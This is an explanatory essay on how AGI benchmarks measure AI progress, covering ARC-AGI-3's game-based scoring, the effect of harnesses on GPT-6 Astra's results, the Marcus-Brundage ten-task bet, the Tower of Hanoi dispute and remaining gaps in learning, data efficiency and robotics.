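Keeping the puzzles secret protected the test less than Chollet had hoped. A company can ask a model to invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions, and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, the private puzzles may be mostly familiar to the model. The *ARC-AGI-3* report suggests that this has happened, intentionally or not. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, it gave the model grids of plain numbers and didn't mention the name of the test. The model still referred to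 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code that ARC-AGI uses. This shows that the model had seen a lot of ARC-AGI material, but not how much of its score came from that.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. A first attempt goes roughly like this:

1. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Nothing explains what they represent or how to win.
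2. She presses one of up to five keys, or clicks on a square, and looks at what has changed. The game waits for her, so fast reactions don't help.
3. After a few tries she knows what she can move, and starts testing what the other objects do.
4. She works out the goal, often by finishing the first level, which is easy enough to complete partly by luck.
5. Later levels add new rules that she has to combine with the old ones.

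One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys. The designers made 25 games public and kept 110 private, and deliberately made the private games different from the public ones.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level it is:

(actions by the human baseline / actions by the AI)²

If a typical successful person needs 10 actions to finish a level and the AI needs 20, the AI gets 25% for that level. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, so an AI that matched the human baseline on the first three and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. So a score of 40% doesn't mean the AI finished 40% of the games.

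The human benchmark is set above the average tester's performance. ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The baseline for each level is the median among only those who completed it. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

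Models started far below that, with no leading model scoring more than about 0.5% on the private games when the test came out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning from move to move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the second set-up, at its highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games.

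| Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | |

Faisal gives the scores for the last three models.

### Why one model has two scores

When a language model plays a game, software passes it the current state of the game, sends its move back, and controls how much of the earlier conversation it can still see. Engineers call this software a harness. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's model. It lets the model write notes to itself, but OpenAI found that it dropped the oldest messages once the record got long and deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its earlier moves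 but not the reasoning behind them.

OpenAI's alternative keeps the reasoning and summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also cut the cost of testing Astra from $26,000 to about $19,000.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at full effort. Constantin also warns against a comparison that spread widely after the launch, of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

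The headline gives the harness too much credit. OpenAI's harness contains no information about the games, such as what the guards do or where the exit is. People who took the test also remembered their thinking from a moment earlier, so the 99.9% is the better figure for comparing Astra with them. For comparisons with other companies' models, the 62.7% is better. The lower figure also shows a weakness, because a model that took good enough notes wouldn't need to keep its reasoning.

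Other harnesses do prepare the model for the task. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build some while looking at only three of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. The paper reports about 99% on the public games, using models that score very little without such help. This is useful engineering, but the people who gave the model this method deserve part of the credit.

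Astra did something similar without being told to. Its notes described the games in its own shorthand, with plans such as "retract10 to2", meaning it should shorten one of the coloured mechanisms. When ARC Prize let it run code in a separate test, it wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added others for fighting guards and predicting patrols. On the task-level reading, the model came up with its own logic for that maze, because nobody had prescribed one.

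### How much the games prove

ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of life, so a model that learns them quickly may still be unable to do open-ended work such as running a school.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company trained Astra on games made to resemble these. The difference between the public and private games makes such training less effective, but not useless. The rise from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months, with the same kind of set-up, could come from better general ability, practice on similar games, or both.

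The prize competition shows how effective practice can be. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that runs on a single graphics card and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. It learns each game only by keeping files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses, without changing its weights. But Frieder built the system for this contest and, for one submission, trained the model further with rewards. The system can adapt to new games of this type, which is less impressive than adapting to an unfamiliar kind of game.

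The most informative score on a new version of the test is the one from its first day, before anyone has practised. The best systems scored only a few per cent when ARC-AGI-2 appeared and less than 1% when ARC-AGI-3 did, though ordinary people could do both without training. Sol's results suggest that the harness caused part of the second failure. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can create new ideas. If models do well on it immediately, that will be much stronger evidence of generality than the 99.9%.

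ARC-AGI-3 is close to the test that Landgrebe and Smith asked for. Their prediction looked right in March and wrong in September.

### Ten tasks and a bet

Tests with exact scores favour activities that a computer can mark. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, chose a wider range for a bet they made in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

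1. Watch a new film, follow the plot, and know when to laugh.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making anything up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description by someone who isn't an expert.
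7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same condition.
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, as decided by judges that both men accept. Some adaptation to each task is allowed, but ten unrelated systems would not count. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, while Marcus would give $2,000 if he lost.

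When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten as far as he knew, as quoted in the Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*. A few days later he apparently put Astra's total at one or two, according to an unsigned news summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*. The judges haven't ruled, so the count is the opinion of a party to the bet.

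A total of zero seems too low, though the wording of the tasks makes it defensible. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence for part of the fourth task, and OpenAI points to GPT-5.6 Sol beating a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended. But the task covers "almost any" video game, including fast three-dimensional ones. On the tenth task, AI has written computer-checked proofs of several famous results, but the bet requires success on all 20 of 20 papers that other people wrote. The mathematics of 2026 may also be as important as Nobel-winning work, but it is harder to call paradigm-shifting before people have understood it.

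Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe something more like superintelligence. The objection is right about the seventh, eighth and ninth, which hardly anyone can do. A system that completed the first six would still need two of the last four to win the bet for Brundage. Falling short of eight would therefore be much weaker evidence about generality than reaching it.

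### The Tower of Hanoi

A dispute from 2025 shows that a test can also mislead in the other direction. In June, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models on puzzles that the researchers could make harder one step at a time. In the best-known puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 3 disks take 7 moves, 10 take 1,023, and 20 take more than a million.

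The models solved small stacks but failed completely beyond a certain size. They also wrote *less* reasoning as they approached that size. Even giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle barely helped. A short program can follow that procedure perfectly, so here the models failed because they couldn't stick to a prescribed logic.

A reply by Alex Lawsen, which began partly as a joke, made three objections. The first was that the models had a limit on the length of their answers, and the full list of moves for 15 disks wouldn't fit. The second was that some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models had lost marks for not solving them. The third was that models could write a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi when asked for one instead of a list of moves.

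The river puzzles were a plain mistake in the test. The limit on length is a weaker explanation, because some models were already failing at around ten disks, and the 1,023 moves needed for ten would have fitted within the limit. The programs suggest that the models knew the method but slipped when working through the moves, as most people would.

Researchers at Cognizant largely solved the problem of slips in November 2025. They gave each move to fresh copies of a small OpenAI model and had the copies vote on it. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle without an error. People had supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, so the success was due more to careful design than to the model. Newer models can do more of that design themselves. Astra's programs for the maze game are considerably harder to write than one for the Tower of Hanoi, whose solution is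 in many textbooks.

### Learning that lasts

The weaknesses people still report in late 2026 tend to be broader than failure on a particular puzzle. One is the lack of lasting learning that Sutton objects to. Astra can master a game, but it starts the next one with no memory of the last unless software supplies its notes.

Better notes can make up for some of this. The winning paper in the 2026 ARC Prize competition, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done, which it can search with code. A record works well for facts and rules, but probably less well for skills that people pick up gradually and can't easily write down, such as a video editor's sense of when to cut.

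### Data

Models also need far more data than people do. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by age 13, so the model received roughly a hundred thousand times as much language. The comparison is a little unfair because it leaves out what the child has learned by seeing, which LeCun emphasises.

Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 narrows the complaint to training, where the model uses an enormous quantity of data. Once a game begins, it learns from fewer actions than people need. Chollet's definition of intelligence counts both the training data and the actions, so a model can be very efficient in the game and still rate poorly overall.

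Some researchers are trying to do without the early training. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on only about 1,000 puzzles. Training took an hour and a half, and the network solved 44% of the public test puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI but only 7% in the second. Faisal reports that by December 2026 another small model trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the second version's public leaderboard, though it may have used more examples. These networks can only solve ARC puzzles. Nobody has yet trained a broadly capable model on only as much language as a child hears.

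Astra's best run also cost much more than human testing, at about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a $5 bonus for finishing. AI prices tend to fall quickly, so this difference may not last.

### Physical work and supervision

None of these tests involves moving anything. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the bet to depend on progress in robot hardware. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition for robot software, set 50 realistically simulated household tasks. The winner scored 26%, even though the organisers had supplied 200 human demonstrations of each task. That result is a year old and has probably been beaten, but it shows how far robots were behind chatbots, since they did badly even at tasks they had been prepared for.

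In computer work, AI still struggles mostly with long jobs that nobody has specified exactly. The AGI Society lists Astra's scores on two recent tests of such work as 41.4% (AutomationBench) and 59.3% (Agents' Last Exam). In October 2026, the news site Decrypt reported that AI was writing most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure covers everything from a single correction to doing half the work, so it doesn't measure how much the people did. But AI companies have prepared their models most thoroughly for programming, and even there only about one change in eight went through without human help.
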